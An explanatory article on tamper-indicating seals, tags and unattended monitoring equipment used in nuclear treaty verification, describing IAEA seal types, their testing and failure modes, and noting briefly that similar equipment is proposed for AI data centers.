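# Tamper-indicating seals, tags and unattended monitoring equipment in treaty verification

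## What seals, tags and unattended monitors do

Treaty inspectors leave tamper-indicating seals, tags and unattended monitoring equipment in places they cannot watch in person. A seal should show afterwards whether anyone opened a container, door or instrument case. A tag identifies one particular object. Unattended monitors are cameras, radiation detectors and other sensors that record or transmit data with no inspector present. Most experience with this equipment comes from nuclear verification, though some researchers now propose similar equipment for the data centers that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

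Before sealing a container of plutonium powder in a storage vault, an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, weighs the container, measures its radiation and compares the results with the operator's books. The inspector then threads a wire through the lid and body, closes the ends inside a coin-sized seal, and records which seal it is. A year later, an inspector returns to check the container. According to an IAEA brochure on safeguards, this means examining the enclosure, the identity of the seal and the integrity of the seal. The enclosure matters because someone could leave the seal intact and cut a hole in the back of the container. If everything is in order, last year's measurements still hold and nobody has to repeat them.

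If the wire is broken, a forklift may have caught it or someone may have taken plutonium out, and the wire alone will often not show which. Either way, the agency can no longer rely on the old measurement and has to measure again. If the seal closed off a whole store, the agency has to take stock of the whole store. An IAEA Bulletin article from the 1970s called re-establishing an inventory "a very costly and time-consuming task". Instruments have improved since then, but an intact seal still lets inspectors take a quick look instead of repeating a measurement.

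An intact seal lets inspectors keep relying on an earlier measurement of the contents. It cannot correct an error in that measurement, and it provides no evidence about material that the state never declared.

### Seals, locks, alarms and tags

People who buy security equipment often confuse seals with locks and burglar alarms, according to Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*. Both worked on a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, whose job was to try to defeat seals. A lock resists or delays entry. A seal does neither, and ordinary cutters will open many of them. It records that entry took place, but the entry is detected only if somebody later inspects the seal. A burglar alarm reports an intrusion at once, whereas material may have been gone for months by the time someone inspects a seal.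 However, a simple seal needs no power, communications line or guard force standing by.

Seals come as brittle foils, adhesive tapes, crimped cables, enclosures that show signs of opening, and electronic devices that detect a break in a wire or an optical fiber. The main practical division is between passive seals, which need no power while attached, and active seals, which use electronics to check themselves and record events.

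A tag identifies an object so that inspectors can check whether it is the same one as before. Johnston and Garcia give a car's license plate as an everyday example. A tag used for security must be hard to counterfeit and hard to "lift", which means moving it undamaged to another object without anyone noticing.

Seals and tags overlap in function. If a seal were one of thousands of identical metal caps, a cheat could cut it off, open the container, close it and attach a new cap, and the inspector would find an undamaged seal. Every seal therefore needs a unique identifier, which is any mark that distinguishes one item from all others. The simplest kind is a serial number, and a random pattern that is hard to copy is stronger. A tag also has to reveal attempts to remove it, which makes it partly a seal.

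Defeating a seal means opening it and closing it again, with the original or a counterfeit, so that the next inspection misses it. Cutting the wire and removing the plutonium does not defeat the seal, because the next inspector will see the cut wire. Johnston and Garcia conclude that defeating a lock is mostly about beating hardware, while defeating a seal is "primarily about fooling people".

Johnston and Garcia treat the metal or plastic object as only part of what needs testing. The rest is the use protocol, which covers everything done with a seal from purchase to disposal, including shipping, storage, installation, inspection, record-keeping and training. Even a well-made seal fails if a cheat can steal blanks from a storeroom, or if the inspector looks only at the number. Johnston and Garcia often found that the owners of a seal had never properly written down its protocol.

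### From one seal to a verification system

The basic method of nuclear verification is to compare a state's accounts with what inspectors weigh and measure themselves. Nuclear Engineering International calls containment and surveillance "important complementary measures". These use seals, enclosures and cameras to show that material already counted has not been touched. They protect continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it.

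A seal suits a container that should stay shut, but a reactor has to be open while its fuel is changed, which can take weeks. The IAEA uses cameras and radiation detectors to record the work, and inspectors check the record against what the operator declared, either afterwards or as it arrives. Seals and monitoring equipment also protect each other. For example, Wagman notes in *Small device, big effect* that the agency puts seals on its own surveillance cameras.

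Nearly all experience with this equipment comes from two families of agreements. The larger is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on their nuclear material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025. The IAEA checks whether each state is keeping its word, but it does not guard the material against theft, which is the state's responsibility.

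The other family is the arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the two governments verified some of these with satellites and presumably spies. For the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the strategic treaties START and New START, they also declared the numbers, types and locations of their treaty-limited items (the weapons or components whose number a treaty restricts) and let the other side's inspectors check, aided in part by unique identifiers on individual missiles.

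In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to an agency video reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of seals varies from year to year without much of a trend. The agency's figures are 23,600 for 2020, about 27,900 for 2021 and 26,000 for 2023.

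IAEA inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, and the agency says it visited over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. That averages roughly eleven days a year for each location, but sites with sensitive material get more attention, so many others get less. The agency leaves so much equipment at these sites because, for the rest of the year, that equipment is largely how it knows what is happening inside a building.

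### An adversary that owns the building

In treaty verification, the potential cheat is the host, meaning the state or operator under inspection (Johnston and Maerli, 2003, *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*). Most security equipment, by contrast, protects the owner's property on the owner's premises against outsiders or a disloyal employee. The host owns the material, the building and the wall on which the inspector mounts the camera, and its staff work there every day, often with nobody watching them. Secrecy rules may forbid foreigners to touch a container, in which case the host's staff attach the seal while the inspector watches. Johnston and Maerli mention, with some exasperation, a proposal to use the security fences at Russian nuclear sites to help with treaty monitoring, even though the Russians owned the fences and were the ones to be monitored.

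The host state also has resources that a burglar lacks. Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state has a million to a billion times the people and money of an individual or small group. That ratio comes from comparing head counts, and it overstates the practical advantage because a government can tell only a few people about a secret operation. The kind of resources matters more than the amount. A state with a nuclear industry has national laboratories and can hire specialists in electronics, encryption and surreptitious entry. It can collect or manufacture copies of a seal and practice on them for years before touching the real one. Its operatives are obeying their government, so they face little of the personal risk that deters an ordinary thief.

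No known seal is certain to withstand everything a national laboratory can do. A less demanding standard is that a seal should make the declared stock a less attractive source of weapons material than a secret plant. A state can leave the sealed store alone and build such a plant, and Baker finds that the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The argument has merit, but it is least reassuring where the declared material is already close to weapons use, because building a secret plant would then take much longer than diverting that material.

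### Equipment that both sides must trust

The equipment runs unattended where the host could tamper with it, so the inspector must be able to trust its data as well as rely on it to keep running. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) sets two main requirements. A device must work without failure while the inspector is away, for example for three months, and anyone reading its data must be able to recognize falsified data. The second requirement is part of authentication, the inspector's assurance that the equipment is genuine and unaltered and that its data are true. A camera fails this requirement if the host can feed the recorder last week's pictures of a quiet vault without being detected.

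The host also worries that the same camera might contain a hidden transmitter, show a secret process, or start an electrical fire. Certification is the host's assurance that equipment is safe and does not reveal secrets. Johnston and Maerli observe that a host can insist on understanding and approving any monitoring hardware that enters its facilities, so the inspector cannot rely on keeping the design secret.

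Providing one assurance can undermine the other. A host that takes a device apart in private to look for a transmitter could also alter it, but the host has no reason to accept a closed box that the inspector lets nobody open. Washington and Moscow alternate as host and inspector, so any intrusive feature that one government demands will also be used in its own buildings.

### Two ways to be wrong

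An inspector examining a scratched seal can pass one that somebody tampered with (a false accept) or fail one that nobody did (a false reject). Johnston and Garcia describe a trade-off between these errors, set by the threshold at which the inspector decides that the marks amount to tampering. If the threshold is low enough that every scratch counts, fewer attacks get through but more untampered seals fail. A higher threshold has the opposite effect. Only a better seal or a better way of reading it reduces both errors together.

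Suppose inspectors check 24,000 seals a year, a real figure, and that the following invented rates apply. One seal in 10,000 has been tampered with, and inspectors catch 90 percent of these but also wrongly reject one intact seal in 1,000. In a year they would raise about two correct alarms and 24 false ones. Roughly eleven of every twelve alarms would be wrong, even though the inspection sounds very accurate. This ratio gets worse as cheating becomes rarer.

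A false reject is more serious in treaty verification, where it can lead to an accusation that a government broke its word, than in a shop, which can throw away a jar of pills with a doubtful lid. Johnston and Maerli expect the political consequences to raise the standard of proof, so that inspectors need clearer evidence than a plant's own guards would. The agency can respond to a doubtful seal by measuring the contents again before anyone makes an accusation, but then every false reject requires a measurement that the seal was meant to make unnecessary.

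A host could also exploit false alarms. Johnston and Garcia describe burglars who rattle a bank's windows night after night until the police stop coming, and then break in. Similarly, if seals kept breaking in plausible accidents, inspectors might take broken seals less seriously.

### What can count as evidence

Design analysis and laboratory attacks are two of the five kinds of evidence about how far these devices can be trusted. Design analysis can show which attacks a device rules out in theory and which it leaves open, but not whether the factory built it as drawn or whether inspectors will read it correctly. Laboratory attacks test the real device. A successful attack proves that a seal can be defeated, and Johnston and Garcia's team had demonstrated 289 defeats on 198 designs. If an attack fails, that is much weaker evidence about the seal, because the best attack may be one nobody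 has thought of yet. Such tests can also overstate how well inspectors detect tampering, because inspectors who know an attack is coming are more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary working day.

Negotiations and joint trials between states show what governments will allow into their buildings and what they refuse, which laboratory tests cannot show. They are weaker evidence about security, since both sides may accept a device precisely because it collects little information.

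The record of equipment in use covers reliability, cost and political disruption, as in Iran, where the IAEA (2026) stopped all verification in the field in February 2026. The IAEA reports better than 99.9 percent availability for its cameras, electronic seals and other field systems, but it calculates this figure from system failures, so the figure doesn't measure undetected tampering. Baker's finding that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure has the same limitation, because a defeat that nobody detected would not be recorded. By Baker's count, there were also at most a few known attempts at serious violation for those systems to catch.

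Unlike nuclear monitoring equipment, early designs for monitoring AI data centers have no history of use. They can show which nuclear monitoring tools engineers expect to reuse and where computer chips raise problems that a drum of plutonium does not.

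## Passive seals: metal caps, adhesive labels and optical bundles

According to Wagman, the IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, about three in every five seals it verified that year. A passive seal keeps no record of when something happened, so an inspector can judge it only by its physical condition on the day of the visit. A good design therefore needs a unique identifier and a part that changes irreversibly when someone opens the seal.

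Most of these are loop seals, which close around the two ends of a wire or cable.

### The metal cap

Since the 1960s the IAEA's standard loop seal has been a small copper and brass cap, known as the E-CAP or CAPS seal. Staff number each seal and scratch random patterns into its inner surfaces by hand (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024, *Puck Passive Loop Seal*). The agency records these marks before it issues the seal to an inspector.

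At the site, the inspector passes a multistranded wire around the item, runs the wire between the seal's base and its double copper cap, and snaps the cap onto the base. The closed seal hides the scratches, so anyone who wants to copy them has to open it or get hold of it before the inspector uses it.

On the next visit the inspector examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire, attaches a new seal, and takes the old cap, base and wire back to Vienna. At headquarters a laboratory checks returned equipment, including seals, for radiation, and staff compare the marks inside the cap with the original record. A counterfeit cap stamped with the right number might well fool the inspector on site, but the scratches inside it would not match the record.

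The drawback is that the agency cannot check the scratches until the seal reaches Vienna. By then the inspector has left and a new seal closes the container. If the scratches do not match, inspectors have to return to the site and repeat the measurements.

Metal caps also require considerable labor. The IAEA reported in 2016 that it distributed and verified about 16,000 a year, or about 64 a day over 250 working days. Someone has to mark and record each cap, bring it back and compare it with the record. Staff also tracked by hand where each seal was, when it was attached and who attached it.

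White and colleagues also raise a security objection. An adversary has more time to plan an attack on a seal the longer it stays on a container, and more time to exploit any weakness in the design the longer that type of seal stays in service. The metal cap does well on the first count because checking it means replacing it, but badly on the second because it has been in use for half a century.

### Adhesive labels

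An adhesive seal is a label that the inspector sticks across the gap between a lid and its container, or over a screw or cabinet door. Some labels combine a strong glue with a weak, brittle film, so that the film tears before the glue releases. Others have several layers that bond firmly in some places and loosely in others, so peeling the label separates them along a hidden pattern and reveals a word such as VOID. Pressing the label down again does not restore the layers. The inspector checks the label's number and edges by eye and looks for any sign of the pattern.

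Adhesive labels are quick to apply and need no wire or hasp, but they work only if the glue holds. Dust, paint or a rough surface can keep it from bonding. Heat and damp can loosen a corner over months, and the result looks much like tampering. Longer use also gives a cheat more time to try warming, chilling or dissolving the glue to remove the label intact. Adhesive seals therefore suit jobs that last hours or days, such as sealing a row of containers overnight until the inspectors finish counting them.

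*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes a shrink wrap that covers the whole object instead of only the lid. The inspector wraps the object in several layers of film, each printed with a different ink pattern, applies heat, and photographs the result to compare at the next visit.

### The Cobra seal

The Cobra seal replaces the wire with a cable containing many optical fiber cores. The inspector loops the cable through the container's closure and brings both ends into the seal body. Closing the body cuts some of the cores at random. When the inspector shines a light through the cable, only the uncut cores light up, and a camera records the pattern. At the next inspection, a second photograph should match the first.

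Nobody chooses which cores to cut, so the manufacturer cannot make a matching seal on request. Anyone who buys a second Cobra seal and closes it will get a different pattern. Someone who cut the cable elsewhere and rejoined it would have to realign the cores so that light reached the same points as before.

The seal body is still a target, because a cheat might drill into it to free the ends of the cable. Smartt and Gastelum show a version, the Cobra 5, with particles of hematite (a shiny iron mineral) embedded in the body. Drilling would disturb the particles irreversibly. A reader can check for this on an object as small as a seal, but Smartt and Gastelum judge that the method would not be feasible on an entire wall or even a large cabinet panel.

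Inspectors can check on site whether a Cobra seal's pattern matches, but in 2016 the IAEA was deploying only about 2,000 a year, compared with 16,000 metal caps. It typically used the two together to improve reliability. A cheat then has to defeat two seals that work on different principles. However, a second seal also adds to the risk of accidental damage, for example by a forklift, and a doubtful result from either seal needs an explanation.

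### Glass, ceramic and other materials that are hard to repair

A seal's material can also make it hard to repair. By 2015 the IAEA had a prototype glass seal, and two US laboratories, Sandia National Laboratories and Savannah River National Laboratory, had developed a ceramic one. Glass and ceramic shatter instead of holding together around a hole, and a cheat would struggle to reassemble the fragments. Savannah River added a transparent coating that glows under ultraviolet light, so an inspector can look for places where it is missing or disturbed.

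Anodized aluminum can reveal tampering. Anodizing grows a layer of aluminum oxide on the surface, with a different texture and crystal structure from the metal underneath. A cut through the oxide exposes the bare metal.

All of these seals are easy to check, since an inspector needs little more than a close look, perhaps with a camera or lamp. According to Smartt and Gastelum, the damage must be obvious enough for the inspector to notice, and the seal must survive a working nuclear plant, where ordinary activity scratches and breaks things. Brittle seals are less likely to survive. A glass seal that shatters under a drill may also shatter when a trolley hits it, leaving the same fragments for the inspector to find.

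### The field verifiable passive seal

Replacing the metal cap took a long time. Enders, Baird and colleagues, who all worked at the IAEA, wrote in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (2021) that the seal was "so ingrained into the culture of Safeguards" that replacing it was a significant challenge. Its successor had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and be acceptable to other authorities that would share it. In 2020 the IAEA published about 40 requirements, including that inspectors could verify the new seal in place with few external tools.

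The IAEA announced the field verifiable passive seal in 2022, having developed it in-house with a member state's support. According to the *Nuclear Verification* chapter of the agency's annual report for 2022, staff took 12 months to go from concept to authorized seal. In that time they designed, prototyped and assessed thousands of variations, testing some to destruction.

The new seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, a tough plastic, and closes without tools. It has no battery and needs no maintenance. Its parts have etched surface patterns. When attaching a seal, the inspector enters its location into dedicated software and takes three reference photographs, using a reader with a special lens and light. The photographs and location data go to headquarters. At a later inspection, the inspector photographs the seal again with the same kind of reader and compares the new photographs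 with the originals. The reader also logs where and when each seal was attached and by whom.

Checking the seal on site removes the wait for a result from Vienna, and an inspector who finds a mismatch is still next to the container. It also changes what the seal's security depends on. The metal cap hides its marks from the host until an inspector cuts the wire. An inspector can photograph the new seal's pattern while the seal is attached, but so can the host, so the pattern must be hard to copy. The comparison now happens inside the host's building, so the agency must also be able to trust the reader and the stored photographs.

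Inspectors replace a metal cap seal every time they check it, but they can check the newer design and leave it in place. This saves work but gives a cheat more time with the same seal, unless the agency replaces it on a schedule, as White and colleagues recommend.

Wagman writes that the etched patterns ensure nobody can replicate or replace the seals. *Nuclear Verification* more carefully claims that nobody can replicate them "without detection". Both claims describe the design, and neither account gives the rate of false accepts or false rejects needed to judge the photographic comparison.

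The changeover has been slow. The IAEA deployed only "several" of the new seals in 2022 and planned to expand their use from 2023, with hard-to-reach places among the priorities. In August 2025 it reported that the new seal "continues to gradually replace" the metal cap, but did not say what share had been replaced. Metal caps very likely remained in use going into 2026. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, which the IAEA published in January 2026, lists new containment technologies "with improved security and efficiency" among the capabilities for which the agency wants outside support.

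### Sandia's Puck

While the IAEA was developing its own seal, a Sandia team designed a different one, guided by the same published requirements. White and colleagues report the design and tests in unusual detail, including the failures.

The Puck is a transparent plastic disc 30 millimeters across and 15 millimeters high. It contains chopped-up water beads in several colors, made from the absorbent material in diapers. The beads hold an alkaline solution of L-DOPA, a colorless chemical that forms a dark pigment similar to melanin when it reacts with oxygen. As long as the shell keeps air out, the beads keep their colors, and their random arrangement identifies the seal. If somebody drills through the shell, air enters and the beads turn black permanently. Silicone fills the space between the beads and lets oxygen through, so a single small hole eventually blackens the whole interior.

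The wire needs its own protection. It enters and leaves the disc through soft plugs and passes through small teeth that let it slide in only one direction, like those of a zip tie. Below the teeth is a hollow cone. A hard pull on the wire collapses the cone, which lets in air and turns the seal black. The team first planned to hold the wire with adhesive but decided that it would not meet the IAEA's requirement that the wire stay in place under a constant load of at least 30 kilograms, according to an earlier presentation, *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023).

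An inspector must be able to push a blunt wire through the plugs, yet the plugs must keep air out before, during and after insertion. White and colleagues call this the most difficult design challenge.

The team assembled 83 Pucks in an air-free glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, for testing. One turned black after leaving the glovebox, and four more did so after wire insertion. That is a failure rate of 6 percent, though with so few seals the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14 percent. An inspector can discard a seal that turns black immediately, but the color change can take an hour or two. By then the inspector may have left, and the next inspector would find what looks like evidence of tampering.

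The IAEA asks for a seal that survives a fall of 1.2 meters and being stepped on. In mechanical tests, the Pucks showed no damage after falls of up to 3 meters or under crushing forces of up to 350 pounds (about the weight of 160 kilograms).

Heat was more of a problem. The IAEA wanted seals to withstand temperatures from −50 to +150 °C for up to three years, a requirement White and colleagues call "somewhat far-reaching". They kept Pucks at −30, 30, 40, 55 or 70 °C for up to four days, removed two from each temperature every 24 hours, and drilled into one of each pair to see whether it still reacted. The Pucks at 40 °C and below looked unchanged. Those at 55 and 70 °C had darkened, but still turned fully black within an hour or two of drilling. Up to 500 hours of ultraviolet exposure in on-off cycles caused similar darkening.

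To test the effect of radiation, the team put eight Pucks without wires in a chamber with a neutron source for 12 days. Those 6 to 8 inches from the source, at roughly 100 millirem an hour, looked like an unirradiated Puck, and drilling turned them black within 30 minutes. Those touching the source were already so black that drilling made no visible difference. An inspector who found a seal in that state would suspect tampering whether or not any had taken place.

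The most damaging result was that the seals darkened with age, even when unopened. To find out why, the team built 85 Pucks, five in each of 17 design variations. Every version with plugs aged significantly, and after three to four months at room temperature some seals were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for opened ones. Changing the silicone, layering the contents and painting the plugs with clear nail polish made no significant difference. Only the Pucks without plugs stayed fresh for more than four months, but they cannot take a wire.

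White (2024) reports, in slides also titled *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, that five Pucks had turned black after 3 days and about 20 after 128 days. The later count is somewhere between 24 and 29 percent of the seals, because the slides describe 14 variations of five seals each and the paper describes 17. Many IAEA seals have to last a year or more, so at this rate the agency would re-measure many containers that nobody had touched.

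White and colleagues suspect that the plugs' rubbery plastic loses some ingredient over time. Fresh plugs are soft, but after several months they are rigid and brittle, and presumably porous enough to let a little air through. In 2024 the team was looking into other rubbers and different plug dimensions. White also suggests that the aging pattern might help identify a seal because it would be hard to counterfeit. Aging would also make comparison harder, since the inspector's reference photograph would show brighter colors than the seal on the container.

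Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* (2025) covers the Puck and a second version, developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that adds a surface acoustic wave chip. Inspectors can read the chip's identifier at a distance, and the chip also monitors whether the wire is intact. Smartt envisions using it at dry-cask stores of spent reactor fuel, where inspectors have many seals to check and receive a radiation dose while standing next to them.

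### Surviving the environment and surviving an attack

Drop, heat and radiation tests simulate accidents and working conditions, and show how often an untouched seal will look suspicious. The team learned from these tests that the Puck wasn't ready. The tests reveal very little about false accepts, because nobody in them is trying to get into the seal and hide the entry.

In simulated tampering tests, the team drilled sixteenth-inch holes in Pucks and pulled out wires, and the seals turned black as intended. But they did this in ordinary air, and someone who had studied the design would try to keep air out. The makers assemble Pucks in an air-free glovebox, so a host might put a nitrogen-filled bag around an attached seal, open the seal inside it and patch the shell before removing the bag. White and colleagues report no such attempt, so their tests don't show whether it would work. It might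 well fail, since the host would have to keep out nearly all the oxygen and leave no visible repair in a clear shell.

Durability tests of the other seals also don't show whether they resist tampering. An oven test can show that an adhesive label stays on at 40 °C, but a cheat can experiment on a box of spare labels to find any temperature or solvent that lets one come off in one piece. A metal cap that stays shut when dropped may still be easy to counterfeit.

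Testing 1,000 Pucks instead of 83 would give a much better estimate of how many turn black by accident, because accidents happen more or less at random. It would not show how well the seal resists an attacker, who chooses a method deliberately. If the nitrogen bag works on one seal, it will probably work on others, however many survived the drop test.

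## Electronic and fiber-optic seals that record each opening

An active seal, unlike a passive one, has a clock, a memory and a battery, and it records when the loop opens and closes. Staff can open and close the same seal many times, so it suits a store that the operator has to enter every few weeks, where a metal cap would need replacing after every visit.

According to the 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, an independent body assesses every authorized sealing system for vulnerabilities. The handbook does not give the results, and most public information about electronic seals describes their design.

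### How an active loop seal works

The IAEA chose the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) in the 2000s and is now replacing it. An inspector threads an optical fiber through the hasps of a door or container and plugs both ends into a small box. A laser in the box sends a pulse of light into one end about eight times a second, and a detector at the other end checks that each pulse arrives. The fiber can be more than a kilometer long, so one loop can secure a row of containers.

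If someone cuts or unplugs the fiber, the next pulse does not arrive. The electronics record the date and time of the loss and of the light's return, which shows how long the loop was open. An attacker might try to avoid leaving a record by cutting and rejoining the fiber between two pulses. The fiber's core is 9 micrometers across, roughly a tenth of the width of a hair, and the IAEA knows of no way to splice it in that time. An attacker might instead feed imitation light to the detector while the loop is open.

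The log also needs protection, because a host who could edit it could delete the record of an opening. Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn explain in *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities* how a later design, the Ceramic Seal, protects its log. For each message, the seal calculates a short code from the message, a secret key, the seal's identity number, a running count and the time. The inspector's reader holds the same key and repeats the calculation. If the host has changed a recorded time from 14:20 to 14:05, the two codes differ. If the host has deleted message 57, the count jumps from 56 to 58. An old message played back in place of a new one carries an old count. Encrypting the log to hide its contents is a separate, optional step.

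All this depends on keeping the key secret. In EOSS, microswitches detect anyone opening the housing, and a foil of fine wires lines the inside to detect drilling. If either is triggered, the electronics erase the keys. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years powers the erasure, so removing the main batteries does not prevent it. Without the keys, the seal cannot produce valid messages, and the inspector knows that something has happened to the box. A faulty switch could also cause the keys to be erased.

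To read the log, an inspector attaches a reader to the seal. Technicians can chain together up to 32 nearby seals and read them all through one connection. The seals can also send their data to a surveillance system or to headquarters.

### From VACOSS to the Ceramic Seal

The IAEA's first electronic seal was VACOSS, the Variable Coding Seal System. Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research center, developed it, and according to *Containment and Surveillance*, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, introduced it after 1990. VACOSS was reusable, recorded each opening and could be checked on site. According to a Sandia overview, also titled *Containment and Surveillance*, its memory held only ten fiber events, and it could run for 18 months on two lithium batteries. If each opening and each closing counts as an event, five visits to a storage area would fill the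 memory.

By 1998 the IAEA wanted much more from an electronic seal. Its requirements, which the Sandia overview lists, included:

- memory for 1,000 events, including attempts to open the case
- authentication with keys of at least 128 bits
- more than two years on one set of batteries, with one reading a day
- operation from −35 to +75 °C

Germany's support program for the IAEA developed EOSS with Euratom's participation (Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues, 2004). EOSS has stronger authentication and encryption than VACOSS. Its security-critical parts are in an inner compartment, separate from the batteries and connectors in the outer one, so a technician can change a battery without access to the cryptographic keys. The IAEA's minimum tests for new equipment, like the Puck's tests, measure durability, covering heat, humidity, vibration, shock, drops and electromagnetic fields.

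The T-1 seal later replaced the reader's cable with a two-way radio link, and the IAEA accepted it for one facility, a US plutonium store at the Savannah River Site. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) describes the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA), which Sandia developed after the T-1. Each RMSA seal monitors its own fiber loop and sends encrypted messages to a nearby unit called a translator, which stores them and forwards them to an on-site or remote computer. The seals also keep messages in their own memory, so the record can survive a break in the radio link.

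RMSA also changed the keys so that each seal signs its messages with a private key and the inspector checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create new signatures. A shared secret key would let anyone who extracted it from a stolen reader forge messages.

Seals that transmit by radio can alert the IAEA to an opening long before the next inspection, and they spare inspectors the radiation dose from reading seals by hand. RMSA seals also report their own condition. If these reports stop, the cause might be a dead battery, a steel cask blocking the signal or deliberate jamming, so someone has to check on site. As of 2013, the IAEA had not fully accepted wireless networks.

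The Ceramic Seal adds electronics to Sandia and Savannah River's brittle single-use seal, which is 25 millimeters high and 24 millimeters across. Conductive layers called tamper planes run through the interior, and the electronics check that signals still pass through the planes and that the cap is connected to the base. The inspector loads the keys after closing the seal. Keys can be loaded only once, so a cheat who opens the seal cannot reprogram it. Smartt and colleagues expected it to last 12 years under stressed conditions.

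The prototype's electronics do not monitor the wire. If someone cuts the wire and leaves the body alone, the log does not record the cut, and the inspector has to find it by eye or with a separate instrument. In this respect the Ceramic Seal is closer to a metal cap seal with an added electronic log than to EOSS. The laboratories planned field trials for 2015 and 2016, but *Future directions for C/S technologies and approaches* (Smartt, 2019) does not list the seal among those deployed or upcoming.

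None of these seals detects a hole cut in the back of the container. Oak Ridge National Laboratory designed a conductive fabric that wraps the whole container, with small sensors that measure the electrical resistance between points on the fabric. In one test, researchers cut down the middle of a sheet about 30 centimeters square. The resistance rose from 5.29 to 5.42 ohms, about 2.5 percent, before the sheet came apart and the reading jumped. A drill hole would presumably cause a smaller change, and resistance also varies slightly with temperature, so the alarm threshold would have to catch a hole without responding to temperature changes. The team was still working out how closely to space the sensors.

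### How many are in use, and what replaces EOSS

The IAEA's yearly totals do not count electronic seals separately. Hymel puts the number at about 2,000 a year around 2006, compared with about 30,000 passive seals. For 2021, subtracting Wagman's count of passive seals from the IAEA total leaves fewer than 11,000 seals of all other kinds, which is only a loose upper limit for electronic seals. The true number could be far lower, since the total may count a reusable seal each time an inspector checks it.

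The IAEA was already preparing to replace EOSS in 2019, when Smartt listed a new electronic seal under development there. This was very probably the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS). In August 2025 the IAEA reported that the AUAS had started to replace EOSS and was in place at eight facilities in four states. The agency had also finished designing a wireless version in 2024. The IAEA's notice *Testing and assembly of Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS)* (2024) invited companies to quote for testing and assembling the seal, so production was probably still at an early stage. The word "asymmetric" suggests that the AUAS uses public-key signatures, as RMSA does. The IAEA had already stated a preference for such signatures in its 1998 requirements.

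### Comparing a log with other records

The IAEA explained in 2016 that operators may attach and detach electronic seals themselves, and that inspectors later compare the log with what the operator declared. For example, an inspector might read the seal on a storeroom door and find that the loop opened at 14:03 on 12 March and closed at 14:20. This agrees with the operator's declaration that staff went in at about that time to repair a lamp, and with footage from a camera facing the door, which shows two people carrying a ladder in and back out. The seal shows only that the loop was open for 17 minutes, so the inspector relies on the camera for what went in and out.

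The records could also disagree in several ways:

| Seal log | Operator's declaration | Camera | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open 14:03 to 14:20 | No entry | Door opens | An undeclared entry, or a visit that the operator forgot to report. The inspector needs to check the contents again. |
| Open 14:03 to 14:20 | Entry at 14:00 | Door stays shut | Staff unplugged the fiber but did not go in, the camera took pictures too rarely, or the pictures are false. |
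| Open 14:03 to 14:20 | No entry | Door stays shut | A loose connector or damaged fiber, or an undeclared entry hidden by false pictures. |
| Open 14:03 to 14:20 | Five-minute entry | Door open for 17 minutes | The declaration is wrong, and the operator has 12 minutes to explain. |
| No opening | Entry at 14:00 | Door stays shut | The operator canceled the repair, or declared the wrong day or door. |
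| No opening | Entry at 14:00 | Door opens | The seal failed, or someone defeated it. |
| No opening | No entry | Door opens | An undeclared entry, with a seal that failed or that someone defeated. |

The last two cases raise the most doubt about the equipment. A seal that missed one opening may have missed others, so the inspector can no longer rely on an empty log from it. If the fault lies in the design, inspectors have reason to doubt every seal of that type.

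Clock drift can cause a mismatch between the seal's record and the operator's declaration without any cheating. A quartz clock that runs slow by 20 parts per million, a typical tolerance, loses about ten minutes in a year. The inspector can compare the seal's clock with the correct time during the visit and adjust the old entries. Because drift builds up gradually, it should shift neighboring entries by similar amounts, so it cannot explain a single entry that is ten minutes off. It also cannot explain a 17-minute opening that the operator declared as five minutes, because the same clock would lose only about a fiftieth of a second in 17 minutes.

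If the camera takes a picture every 20 minutes, the whole visit could fall between two pictures. Sandia's *Containment and Surveillance* therefore recommends either an interval shorter than the fastest possible removal of the material or a trigger. An electronic seal can trigger the camera as soon as the loop opens.

### What the electronics cost

Electronic seals cost more than passive ones, need equipment to read them and may need regular maintenance, according to Hymel, and a high price does not reliably indicate better security. Reusing a seal recovers some of the money, especially if the operator opens it often and the inspector would otherwise have to travel each time. Reuse saves little on a container that nobody plans to open for years.

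Batteries limit how long a seal can be left unattended. The IAEA gives the main batteries in EOSS a life of two years, while the Sandia overview gives three. RMSA lasts four to five years. Metal cap seals need no battery, and some of the passive sealing bolts that the agency uses underwater can last for decades. EOSS can run on external power in long installations, but in a host's building the host usually supplies that power. Smartt and Gastelum note that long gaps between inspections, underwater sites or a facility's own rules may prevent the use of active devices altogether.

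Electronic seals also become obsolete. The manufacturer of VACOSS stopped supporting it, and the IAEA was phasing out EOSS within about 13 years of choosing it, a much shorter life than the metal cap seal's. Smartt, Brotz and colleagues studied this problem with Jülich by examining how EOSS would serve German reactors through operation, shutdown, spent fuel removal and decommissioning, which together can easily outlast one generation of electronics.

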